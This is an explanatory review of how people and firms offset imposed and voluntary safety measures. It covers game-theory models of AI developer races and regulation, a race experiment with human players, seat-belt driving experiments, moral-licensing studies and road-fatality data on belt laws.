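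The sizes of these effects are illustrative, because Gan fitted the strength of competition so that the developers would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The model also can't compare imposed safety work with chosen safety work. Serving customers earns the developers nothing in it, so if they could choose, they would move all the computing power used for that into safety, whereas a real developer would lose revenue by doing so. The model predicts that after a rule forces developers to do more safety research, the share of computing power they spend on capabilities should rise too. This could be tested in principle, but it would require the companies' internal accounts.

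### When the law regulates only one link in the chain

These race models assume that each developer builds a finished product. But often one company trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it, for example into a medical chatbot. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a law's effect depends on which of the two companies it regulates.

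In the simplest version of their game, the model maker supplies a level of safety β₀ and the adapter raises it to β₁. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety. The maker gets a share δ of the revenue and the adapter gets the rest. Each pays for its own safety work, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount it adds. Their payoffs are:

Maker: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Adapter: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

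Suppose the maker and the adapter share revenue equally, r is 4 and both cost parameters are 1. Each company then earns 2 from every unit of final safety. Once a company has added x units, more safety costs it about 2x per unit, so each stops after adding 1. The maker supplies 1, the adapter raises the total to 2, and each earns 3 after costs.

Suppose a law now requires the adapter's product to have a safety level of at least 1.8. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.8, because the maker can supply no safety and leave the adapter to meet the whole requirement. The adapter then earns 3.6 and spends 3.24 on safety, which leaves 0.36 and is still better than quitting. The maker earns 3.6 instead of 3.

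Without the law, this would have been a bad move for the maker, because the adapter would have added only 1 unit and the maker would have earned 2. The law guarantees the adapter's effort, so the maker can stop contributing.

| Minimum safety levels | Maker supplies | Final safety | Maker earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
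| Maker 1, adapter 1.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Maker 2, adapter 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 on the adapter alone makes the product less safe. Below 1.5, the maker earns more by continuing to contribute. Above 2, the adapter must provide more safety than it did without a law, so final safety rises, although the maker still leaves most of the work to the adapter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum just below the existing level of safety always reduces safety, as long as the two companies share the revenue.

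This is crowding out, but the law regulates the adapter, and a different company drops the safety work it had chosen to do. A regulator who checked only whether the adapter complied would conclude that the law had worked. The offset rate is undefined here because the product already reaches 2, so a minimum of 1.8 adds nothing.

In a second version of the game, the companies invest in performance as well as safety. When the law covers only the adapter, the maker can put all its effort into performance and leave safety to the adapter. That looks more like ordinary offsetting, because one company's legal duty lets another focus on performance.

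### Why companies might want a rule

A minimum of 1 on the maker restores the original outcome, as the third row of the table shows. More surprisingly, much stricter rules on both companies double the product's safety and leave both better off, as the last row shows.

This is possible because each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue that the work brings in. Both therefore do less than would earn them the most in total, which is 2 added units each. They could promise each other to add 2, but the adapter moves last. Once the maker has supplied 2, the adapter earns 5 by adding 1 unit and only 4 by adding the promised 2. The maker would then earn only 2, less than with no agreement, so it has no reason to trust the promise. A law makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

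Here a requirement gets companies to do what they already wanted but couldn't rely on each other to do, so as a pair they have no reason to offset it. But each would still cut its own contribution if the law allowed it, so both minimums have to stay in force.

The result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If most of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, safety brings in less revenue and strict rules are more likely to cost the companies money. The game also has no rival makers, and its regulator can measure safety perfectly. Its main prediction is that makers will do less safety work on models for industries where the law sets a minimum slightly below normal practice and applies it only to the adapter. Researchers could check this by testing models before adapters have changed them.

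### Promises with penalties

The adapter's promise failed because there was no penalty for breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, by Han and three co-authors, examines voluntary promises that developers are penalized for breaking.

In the model, two developers race for a large prize, and each either takes safety precautions throughout or skips them entirely. Skipping them saves money and, in the paper's main example, makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, but it also risks a disaster in which the risk-taker loses everything it would have gained. Because of the extra speed, two risk-takers do better than two cautious developers if the risk of disaster is below about 33% (1 − 1/1.5). If the risk is above about 78%, developers learn to be cautious without any enforcement. Between those two levels, both would be better off if both took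 precautions, but each is tempted to skip them.

The penalty slows the offender down. If it applies to everyone who skips precautions, is effective and takes few resources to impose, it also suppresses worthwhile risk-taking when the risk is below 33%. If it applies only to developers who broke a promise to be careful, those who never promised can keep skipping precautions, and they come to dominate when the risk is low.

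In the middle range, the strategy that succeeds is to offer to take precautions if the rival does too, skip them if the rival refuses, and penalise a rival that promises and cheats. This gives developers a reason to promise, because refusing brings no head start when the other developer races as well. When imposing a penalty slows the punisher as much as the offender, this arrangement leads to less risk-taking than a penalty on everyone. Some cheats still survive, so promises need an effective penalty.

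Promises do better than punishing all risk-taking when the risk is low and penalties are strong, and when the risk is intermediate and penalties are weak. The results are similar when an outside institution, rather than the other developer, imposes the penalties.

Low risk in this model can include a 30% chance of disaster. At that level, two risk-takers can expect 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times as much of the prize as two cautious developers, so skipping precautions is the better outcome in the model, which includes only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, the range in which society should leave risk-takers alone would shrink, and promises would lose much of their advantage over a rule for everyone.

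The model also can't show offsetting by developers who keep their promises, because developers in the model are either safe or unsafe at every step. A real developer could keep a promise to test its AI systems and use the reassurance to release them more widely. The model does predict that lasting promises should depend on what rivals do, as those in some developers' published safety frameworks already do.

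### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether companies could slow down together without a law or even a formal promise. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), while safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if at least one firm's capabilities exceed the level that safety research and institutions have reached.

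The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by moving forward exactly as fast as the threshold. Suppose that a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate a, that its rival's capability lowers them at rate b, and that the hazard above the threshold is constant. The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms can't sustain pacing and they race.
- If it is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both pacing and racing are stable, in the sense that neither firm gains by changing course alone.
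- If it is above (1 − g)a, pacing is stable and racing isn't.

With a = 2, b = 1 and a hazard of 0.3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half of full speed, so the firms race. If safety advances at 0.9 of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing is stable and racing is not. Faster safety progress wouldn't have helped if the firms had kept racing, because in this version any distance above the threshold is equally dangerous. The whole gain comes from the firms becoming more careful, which they do because keeping pace with safety now means giving up much less growth.

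This is the opposite of what the safety-performance tradeoff predicts, because the two models treat safety differently. In the simple race, every extra unit of performance added some danger, and a safety advance reduced that danger. In this model, there is no danger below a certain capability threshold, and faster safety progress makes it easier to stay below it. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether anyone can identify a level of capability at which the risk is negligible.

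Once the firms are keeping pace with the threshold, though, they turn every further safety advance into capability. If the threshold means zero risk, the offset rate is undefined, because there is no remaining harm for an advance to reduce. But a real threshold would probably allow some risk. Suppose it allows a 1% chance of disaster a year, and a safety advance cuts the risk of the current systems to 0.5%. A firm that keeps pace with the threshold then builds more capable systems until the risk is back at 1%. The offset rate is therefore 100% for every advance, which resembles Wilde's theory that people return to a fixed level of risk.

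Offsetting a safety improvement completely may still be a good outcome. Gan's racing developers offset only about a quarter of an improvement in safety research but still face a 66% chance of catastrophe, while the pacing firms offset all of it and stay at 1%. A firm can have a high offset rate because it is deliberately holding risk at a low level. The weakness of pacing is that mistakes can do serious harm. If researchers think a new safeguard is twice as good as it is, a firm that follows the threshold will offset twice as much safety as it gained.

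The model includes no law. In one version, each firm paces only as long as the other does, and both race forever if either breaks away. This threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them after a delay. A firm that secretly races builds a lead before its rival can respond, and a longer delay means a bigger lead. In the middle range of hazard, the firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), reaches a related result for firms that can't restart once they stop. At high risk, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops, and poor information about the rival turns the race into a contest over who gives in first.

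A disclosure duty could therefore reduce risk without requiring any safeguard. If developers had to report on their internal models, each could see whether the others were pacing themselves, and voluntary restraint would be easier to maintain. Developers could also choose to provide this visibility by letting outside evaluators in. In the middle range, where pacing and racing are both stable, a rule might help in an even simpler way, by giving developers a reason to expect pacing from each other.

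Nobody can currently check the cutoffs, because the real hazard and the value of a lead are unknown. It would be easier to test whether developers slow down more when they can see each other's internal progress. Experimenters can also set the risks and rewards themselves, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where people choose between safe and unsafe development in a race.

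## Controlled experiments on imposed and chosen safety

Experimenters can decide who gets a safety device, which removes the self-selection that makes buyers and non-buyers hard to compare. They can also observe the same person with and without the device. Psychologists did both with seat belts in the 1980s.

### Seat belts on a go-kart track

Streff (1986), in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, had 56 psychology students drive a go-kart round an oval clay track. Streff and E. Scott Geller, who supervised the work, published it in 1988 as *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation*. Each student drove two sets of 15 laps, with instructions to go quickly but at a comfortable speed. Streff randomly assigned each student to wear a lap and shoulder belt in both sets, neither set, only the first or only the second.

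In the first set, belted students drove no faster than unbelted ones. They felt only slightly safer, at 5.7 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone sped up in the second set, and students who had just put the belt on sped up the most. Their lap times fell significantly more than those of students who had worn it all along. Streff's analysis of variance implies a gap of about four percentage points.

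Streff called this a contrast effect. A driver who has just done 15 laps without the belt notices being held in place, feels safer and speeds up, while a driver who has worn it from the start has nothing to compare it with. If this is right, people will offset a safety measure most when it is new to them, and researchers who compare people who have always had a device with people who never had it will miss the effect.

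The data give this explanation only limited support. Students who buckled up halfway and students who never wore a belt both drove the first set unbelted, so they are the natural groups to compare, and the difference between them wasn't significant. The students who buckled up had also been the slowest in the first set, so they had more room to improve. Students who took the belt off felt less safe but didn't slow down. Streff suggested that 15 laps without a mishap had reassured them, and that they may not have believed a university would put them in real danger.

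Streff also doubted that the effect was strong enough to matter on real roads. The bumpy clay kept the go-kart's belt locked tight, so students could feel it working, whereas drivers on a smooth road barely notice theirs. And 37 of the 56 students said they had driven fast for excitement or because they liked it.

Streff told every student whether to buckle up, so the experiment tested only imposed belt use. But an assistant noted which students wore a seat belt on the drive to the track, and those who hadn't worn one drove the go-kart no faster than those who had.

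### Motorway drivers who never wore a belt

To investigate why the Dutch seat belt law had reduced deaths by less than expected, Janssen (1994), in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, recruited drivers who always wore a belt and drivers who never did. Levelt (1992), in *Beslissingsprocessen van verkeersdeelnemers* (decision processes of road users), describes the method in detail. The non-wearers drove just over 100 km of motorway twice, once with a belt and once without, while instruments in the car took readings four times a second. They then did two tasks on a closed stretch of road, changing lanes as fast as they could and stopping as late as they dared in front of an obstacle. Janssen also planned to test the regular wearers without belts, but most of them refused.

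| Drivers | Median of the drivers' median speeds | Mean of the drivers' median speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Regular wearers, with belt | 108.3 km/h | 109.4 km/h |
| Non-wearers, without belt | 112.3 km/h | 111.1 km/h |
| Non-wearers, with belt | 115.0 km/h | 112.3 km/h |

When Janssen had non-wearers put on a seat belt, they drove 2.7 km/h faster than they did without one. Each driver served as their own comparison, so a cautious temperament can't explain the difference. Comparing wearers and non-wearers as they normally drove might instead suggest that belts make people careful, because the wearers drove 4 km/h slower. Putting belts on non-wearers resembles a mandate more closely than studying willing users does, because a seat belt law changes the belt use only of people who weren't already buckling up.

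Levelt assumes that belts almost halve the risk of serious injury. In a computer task that Janssen had designed earlier, the chance of an accident rose with the cube of speed and its severity with the square. On those assumptions, a rough calculation shows that going from 112.3 to 115.0 km/h raises the expected harm by about 13%, so the offset rate through speed alone is about 13%. Using the means in the last column gives a rate below 6%.

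Speed was only part of the response. Janssen divided the drivers into four groups, and they came back three times over the following year. Some non-wearers promised to wear a belt, and Janssen made some checks that they kept the promise, while others continued to drive without one. Half of the regular wearers were offered 800 guilders if they caused no accident all year, and the other half were offered nothing. The offer made the wearers who received it drive a little more steadily on the first two return visits and had no other visible effect.

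The new belt wearers drove faster than the drivers who still didn't wear belts, followed other cars more closely, changed lanes at higher speed and stopped nearer to the obstacle. The share of their following gaps that were shorter than half a second rose from 5.5% to 13.4% over the year, while the comparison group ended at 6.7%. The difference in speed had disappeared by the last visit, so a researcher who measured only speed would have concluded that the offsetting had worn off. The growth in short gaps also fits poorly with Streff's contrast effect, which should fade as people forget what driving without a belt felt like.

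The groups were small and the comparison drivers varied a lot, and Levelt agrees with Janssen that the results can't be converted into accident risk. The new wearers were not quite under a mandate, because although they would not have worn belts unprompted, they agreed when an experimenter asked and faced no fine. Since the regular wearers wouldn't unbuckle, nobody knows whether they too had started driving faster when they first chose to wear a belt. Janssen's experiment therefore gives evidence of offsetting among unwilling users, but no comparable figure for willing ones.

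In Janssen's computer task, players offset a safety gain much faster when they knew about it. Each round, they chose a driving speed for the coming month. Driving faster lost them less pay to travel time but caused more accidents, which cost them money. After 100 rounds, Janssen halved the chance of an accident at every speed. Players who knew about the change returned to their old level of risk per hour almost at once, an offset rate of about 100%. Players who didn't know took 40% less risk at first and needed about 200 rounds to return to their old level. Levelt objects that a player who only wanted to earn the most would also have sped up by a few kilometres an hour, so Janssen's task can't show that people aim for a fixed level of risk. In a driving simulation, Hoyes et al. (*Risk homeostasis theory*) found more than full offsetting for some behaviours.

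Levelt also found the motorway results puzzling, because if non-wearers love speed and a belt makes speed safer, they should already have been wearing belts. They were sceptical about belts and didn't report feeling safer on the motorway with one on. Levelt's alternative explanation is that the drivers may have felt that wearing the belt already met the expectations of the observer beside them, which left them freer to be careless in other ways. This effect wouldn't depend on the belt making a crash less harmful.

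### Good deeds that someone else requires

In what psychologists call licensing, people allow themselves to behave a little worse after doing something good. Khan and Dhar (2006) found that 57% of people chose a luxury after imagining a charitable act, compared with 28% of people who had not imagined one. The first group also rated themselves as warmer and more helpful. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Giving Consumers License to Enjoy Luxury*, just imagining a virtuous act was enough to improve people's view of themselves.

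If licensing works through self-image, people should offset chosen safety measures more than required ones, because obeying an order is weak evidence of a person's character. Most of the experiments, though, measure generosity or honesty rather than risk. Chiou and colleagues came closer to measuring offsetting in 2011, when they found that smokers who believed they were taking a dietary supplement smoked more cigarettes. Believing that the supplement protected them could also explain why they smoked more.

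In *Do Good Deeds Make Bad People?*, Clot, Grolleau and Ibanez (2011) varied whether a good deed was compulsory or voluntary. They gave questionnaires to 185 master's students in Montpellier, 123 in business and 62 in environmental subjects. Some students read that their university required them to spend an hour a week for a month on an environmental programme. Others could accept or refuse the same programme, and a control group read nothing about it. All the students then said how much of a €30 prize they would give to an environmental organisation if they won it. The programme was imaginary, but one student in each group of about 30 won the prize.

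| Average gift out of €30 | Business students | Environment students |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 12.22 | 9.80 |
| Required programme | 13.55 | 7.04 |
| Optional programme, everyone | 8.00 | 11.29 |
| Optional programme, those who accepted | 5.21 | 10.77 |
| Optional programme, those who refused | 10.52 | 12.13 |

Clot and colleagues assumed that the environment students cared about the environment and that the business students cared less. They concluded that people who care tend to behave worse after a good deed they were required to do, while people who don't care tend to do so after one they chose. If the same held for AI developers, a law would make the most safety-minded ones less careful about other safety measures, and a voluntary code would have that effect on the rest.

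These numbers only weakly support that conclusion. The significance tests compare environment students with business students under the same condition, and don't compare a required deed with no deed. The environment students' fall from €9.80 to €7.04 is well within the margin of error. They also gave less than the business students when no programme was mentioned, which is odd if they cared more. The business students' fall from €12.22 to €8.00 after an optional programme is the largest difference from the control group, and it fits the licensing prediction. In the version they published in 2016, Clot and colleagues reported that licensing overall did not appear to differ between required and chosen deeds, but they kept the contrast between the two kinds of student.

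### Doing less because someone set a minimum

Requiring people to do something can also make them less willing to do more than is required. In *Distrust*, Falk and Kosfeld (2004) had one player, the principal, rely on the effort of another, the agent. The principal could impose a minimum before the agent chose how much to do, but most principals chose not to. According to the published version, *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), most agents did less under an imposed minimum than they would have done if left free. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

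A weak minimum requirement can reduce average effort even when a stricter one would raise it. Suppose half the agents would do 30 units of work unprompted and half would do none, for an average of 15. A minimum of 10 brings the idle half up to 10, but if the others feel distrusted and drop from 30 to 18, the average falls to 14. A minimum of 20 brings everyone to at least 20, even if they resent it. Consistent with this, Falk and Kosfeld found that the principal's payoff did not consistently rise or fall as control increased.

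Replications have had mixed results. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) repeated the versions with low and medium minimums three times, with 364 people in all. The results largely conflicted with the original, and the hidden costs were mostly small. Other researchers have reproduced the loss of effort. In one variation where the players had an informal agreement, the loss disappeared when the minimum bound the principal as well as the agent.

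Resistance to control and licensing predict different losses. An agent who drops from 30 units to 18 is withdrawing voluntary effort, which is crowding out, rather than using protection to take more risk. The same AI developer could do both. It might use a misuse filter it chose to add as a reason to release a model more widely, and later, when a law requires the filter, stop doing extra testing that the law doesn't mention. The filter's offset rate would be lower under the law, but the public could still be less safe.

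Compulsion could also change when people take risks. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* reports Wilde's view that some people follow top-down rules only under supervision and may take greater risks when they feel free. Neither the go-kart study nor the motorway study could detect this, because the researchers were present whenever they measured driving.

### A race between two players

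Unlike the drivers and students in the previous experiments, the participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) had rivals. The experiment recruited 338 people online to play in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it took nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

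A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, and the researchers added the 10% version later. They had predicted in advance that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk in a separate test would choose unsafe development less often. The results supported neither prediction.

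Cutting the risk from 90% to 60% resembles a safeguard that removes a third of a developer's own expected loss. If players choose unsafe development as often at 60% as at 90%, they keep the whole reduction in expected loss, and the offset rate is zero. But each player saw only one level of risk, like the students on the clay track who were always belted or never belted, so nobody experienced a drop in risk.

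The payoffs also help explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins and earns 110.4 units unless a setback occurs. The setback risk is 10% in the most dangerous version, for an expected payoff of about 99 units, and about 7% in the middle one, for about 103. Both are far more than 59.

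The rival's last move mattered more. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just developed unsafely. Players whose first move was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead, but this result was barely significant, and only after adjusting for the player's first move. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the same model implies that another unsafe choice was slightly more likely with a lead. The researchers looked for all of these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading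 them as cause and effect.

Players chose freely between the two kinds of development in every round, and nobody could require safe development, commit to it or acquire a safeguard. The game therefore did not compare a mandate with a voluntary commitment. The researchers list commitment, monitoring and liability among the things to test next.

A version of the game that compared imposed and chosen safeguards would need to separate the effect of being forced from differences between the players who choose a safeguard and those who don't. The experimenter could ask every player whether they wanted a safeguard, then give a random half what they had asked for and make the safeguard compulsory for the other half. Players who said yes would all have the safeguard and would differ only in whether they had been forced to have it. Within the compulsory half, players who said yes and players who said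 no would differ only in how willing they had been. Janssen's new belt wearers correspond roughly to only one of these groups, the players who said no and got the safeguard anyway.

### From participants to companies

AI developers test many of their own safeguards, so they resemble the players in Janssen's computer task who knew that the accident risk had halved. Those players offset the gain completely and at once. Streff's contrast effect depends on feeling strapped in, which has no obvious counterpart in a meeting about a test report. So a company might offset a safeguard faster than drivers do, at least for its own losses.

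Licensing may carry over less well to companies, because the people who do the good deed are often not the ones who could take advantage of it. Clot and colleagues describe an experiment by Jordan, Mullen and Murnighan (2011) in which 168 students recalled moral or immoral acts, either their own or someone else's. Only memories of their own acts affected their later behaviour. If a safety team builds a filter and executives set the release date, the executives may not feel that they have earned any licence. They could still use the filter to justify the release to customers or investors, but that would be a calculated argument, and they could make it whether or not a law had required the filter.

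A company could also cut its voluntary efforts back to a legal minimum without resenting the law. Its lawyers might advise that exceeding the minimum brings no legal protection, and its investors might ask why it pays for more. Resentment may also be weaker than in the control experiments, where one person singled out another, because a statute that binds every developer doesn't imply distrust of any particular one.

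Competition is the easiest part of a company's situation to reproduce in a laboratory, but each player in the race game saw exactly what the other had just done. Real developers can't see each other's actions that clearly, so they may respond to a rival's speed without knowing whether it was unsafe. The players also had no fines, contracts or shareholders to consider, and their race ended after about nine rounds. Experiments like these can show that a mechanism exists and the direction of its effect, but researchers have to study companies to measure how far a required filter brings forward a release date.

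## What road data show about compelled and willing users of safety devices

Road records cover far more people than any experiment, and those people risk real injury. Some used a safety device because the law required it, and others because they had paid extra for it. But researchers can only estimate how many people would have died without the device, and much of the dispute over offsetting on the roads is about how they make that estimate.

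### Peltzman's forecast and its critics

Peltzman's 1975 article began with engineering studies, which implied that American highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. To test this, he used the relationship between the death rate and economic and other conditions before regulation to forecast the death rate after it, then compared the forecast with actual deaths. He told Chicago Booth Review that the research assistant who did the work couldn't find any benefit. Peltzman was most confident of his finding that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023).

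According to the article, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died and there were more non-fatal accidents. In the interview, Peltzman instead recalled more accidents, milder ones, and no change in driver deaths. If the article is right, drivers kept some of the protection but put people outside the car at greater risk, whereas in the interview's version they offset all of it. The deaths outside the car matter because a flat death rate alone doesn't show that anyone drove differently, since the devices might not have worked or manufacturers might have fitted them without being required to.

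Small assumptions can change a forecast like this a great deal. Suppose the death rate was falling by 2% a year before regulation and kept falling at the same pace for seven years afterwards. A researcher who extends the old trend will conclude that regulation achieved nothing. But if the fall would have slowed to 1% a year without regulation, then regulation had cut the death rate by about 7% by the end of the seven years.

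Critics got different answers from Peltzman's when they changed the data or the statistical model. According to *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, his equations were unstable when reconstructed, which made them useless for forecasting, and his conclusions about young drivers didn't match how often young drivers crashed. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that his result was quite sensitive to changes in the model that they considered reasonable. Their own analysis implied that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, kept the basic model but used richer data, and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham also used data over time to reach their lower estimate of offsetting.

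Peltzman later called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He also said his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response, but Robertson argued in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that the evidence didn't support the theory either.

Even a settled answer wouldn't have separated compelled users from willing ones, because the federal rules made manufacturers fit seat belts but didn't make anyone wear them. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put national belt use at only 19% in 1985, just after New York became the first state to require it. In the years Peltzman studied, American drivers had no choice about the padded instrument panel in a new car, but those who fastened a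 belt did so voluntarily.

### Watching drivers under belt laws

Seat belt laws offer more direct evidence. In 1982, Evans and colleagues compared how closely belt users and non-users followed the car in front in Ontario, where belts were compulsory, and in Michigan, where they were optional. Michigan's belt users had all chosen to wear one, while Ontario's included people who buckled up only because of the law. If those people had responded by taking more risk, Ontario's belt users should have looked less careful, relative to non-users, than Michigan's did. Evans and colleagues found no sign of this.

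Selection affects this comparison in two opposing ways. People who dislike belts may drive less carefully, as Janssen's non-wearers did, and a law moves some of them into the belted group. This would make Ontario's belt users look less careful even without offsetting. But Ontario's remaining non-users were willing to break the law. If they were especially reckless, the belt users would look careful by comparison, even if some had started to follow other cars more closely.

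Another team measured driving in Newfoundland before and after its seat-belt law, with neighbouring Nova Scotia as a comparison. The researchers recorded speed, following distance, the gaps drivers accepted when turning and their responses to yellow lights, and found no increase in risk-taking on any of the four measures.

A longer study in England had mixed results. Drivers took sharp bends significantly more slowly eight to nine months after the belt law took effect than they had a year earlier. On straight two-lane roads, women drove faster than before, but men didn't. The law had no effect on speeds on four-lane roads or on following distances. Drivers probably wouldn't have slowed down on bends if belts had made them generally bolder.

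Roadside measurements can miss some kinds of offsetting. A driver who feels safer wearing a seat belt might set out in a snowstorm instead of staying home, and a roadside observer wouldn't know that the belt had prompted the trip. Death counts reflect all of these decisions, but also many other things.

### Deaths inside and outside the car

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, studied belt use and road deaths in every American state from 1983 to 1997. They counted deaths inside cars separately from deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. If drivers offset the protection of belts by driving less carefully, deaths outside cars should rise. Deaths inside cars could still fall, because belts protect their wearers in a crash.

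They estimated the relationship in three ways, and the answer changed each time.

| How they compared belt use and deaths | Change in deaths inside cars for a 1% rise in belt use | Change in deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Across states and years | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Within each state over time | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Using only the changes in belt use that laws produced | −0.13% | −0.04% (not significant) |

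Belt use appears to increase deaths in the top row, which Cohen and Einav attribute to people being more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. They think earlier researchers, including Garbacz, mistook this pattern for offsetting. Garbacz's later papers found that belt use either made no difference to deaths or was associated with more of them. Comparing each state with itself removes permanent differences between states. The bottom row also accounts for changes in danger over time, provided that states didn't pass their laws in response to rising deaths. Cohen and Einav found no sign that they had.

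The bottom row is also the most relevant to compelled users, because it covers people who buckled up when a law required it. A primary law, which lets police stop a driver just for being unbelted, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. A secondary law, under which police can fine only drivers they have stopped for something else, raised it by about 11. Four states repealed their laws and reinstated them within two years. Belt use dropped sharply after the repeals and rose again as soon as the laws returned, which suggests that many of the people who buckled up because of the law were probably still unwilling.

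Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. They used a newer statistical method because the usual one can give misleading estimates when a law's effect builds up over time. Primary laws cut deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. Secondary laws had a smaller effect, which depended on the method. Deaths outside cars didn't rise consistently under either kind of law.

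The reduction in deaths also grew with time. In one version of the analysis, deaths inside cars were about 5% lower in the year a primary law took effect and about 9% lower four or more years later. If drivers had gradually offset the protection by taking more risks, the reduction should have shrunk, unless belt use was rising fast enough to hide the effect.

### Fewer lives saved than expected

A rough calculation suggests that primary laws should have saved more lives than they did. In states without a law, an average of 30% of people wore belts. Crash tests indicate that belts cut a wearer's risk of death by about 45%. If a primary law raises belt use from 30% to 52% and nobody drives differently, deaths inside cars should fall by about 11%. The actual fall was 5% to 9%, which is somewhere between a fifth and a half smaller than that.

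Maheshri and Winston describe a much larger gap, but they compare percentages that measure different things. They contrast reductions in deaths of 40% to 60% in crash tests and accident reports with about 10% in state data, and attribute the difference to methods that ignore offsetting and look only at people who crashed. The crash-test figure is the fall in one person's risk of death when that person buckles up, while Cohen and Einav's state-data estimate of 0.13% is the fall in all deaths inside cars when belt use rises by 1%. If half of all occupants wear belts, a 45% reduction in risk for each wearer implies that a 1% rise in belt use would cut deaths by about 0.3%. The state data therefore show a little under half of the expected effect, rather than the fifth that Maheshri and Winston's figures suggest.

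Either offsetting or selection could explain the shortfall. If the drivers most likely to crash are also the most likely to ignore the law, the people who start wearing belts because of it will be those who needed them less. Cohen and Einav's estimates of the lives that higher belt use would save are at most about half the federal government's, and they attribute the difference to how the government measures belt use, not to riskier driving.

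The most puzzling shortfall in lives saved came from upgrading a secondary belt law to a primary one. Cohen and Einav found that an upgrade raised belt use by about 13 percentage points. From the usual starting level of about 63%, that should have cut deaths inside cars by roughly 8%, but most of Anderson and colleagues' estimates put the fall close to zero. Drivers may have offset the protection or buckled up mainly when police could see them. Surveyors counted belts in daylight on midweek days, so nobody knows how much belt use rose at night.

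### The estimates that did show a rise

Some versions of the analysis did find more deaths outside cars after a belt law.

| Version | Law | Change in deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Einav, proportional changes, 1983–1997 | Primary from the start | +9% |
| Anderson and colleagues, same model, 1983–1997 | Primary from the start | +10% (marginally significant) |
| Same model, 1983–2019 | Primary from the start | +8% (not significant) |
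| Larger states count for more, 1983–1997 | Upgrade to primary | about +14% |
| Larger states count for more, newer method, 1983–2019 | Upgrade to primary | about +9% |
| Proportional changes, newer method, 1983–2019 | Secondary | +5% (marginally significant) |

Taken at face value, the top row would mean a lot of offsetting. About 35,000 people a year died inside cars and 5,000 outside them. In the same model, primary laws cut deaths inside cars by 6%. If every state had such a law, that would save about 2,100 lives inside cars and add about 440 deaths outside. If the riskier driving also raised deaths inside cars by the same percentage, the belts alone would have saved about 4,700 lives. The net saving of about 1,600 then implies an offset rate of roughly 65%.

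Cohen and Einav call this result a puzzle and doubt that offsetting explains it. It disappears when they measure changes in the number of deaths per mile instead of proportional changes, and belt use itself has no clear effect on deaths outside cars. The result also depends on only the eight states whose first lasting belt law was a primary one. The estimates for upgrades are harder to dismiss because they are consistent with the small reduction in deaths inside cars. The 1983–1997 estimate comes from only six states, while the estimate that runs to 2019 comes from 27. But when Anderson and colleagues extended the data to 2019 with the usual method, the rise for upgrades shrank to about 3% and was no longer statistically significant.

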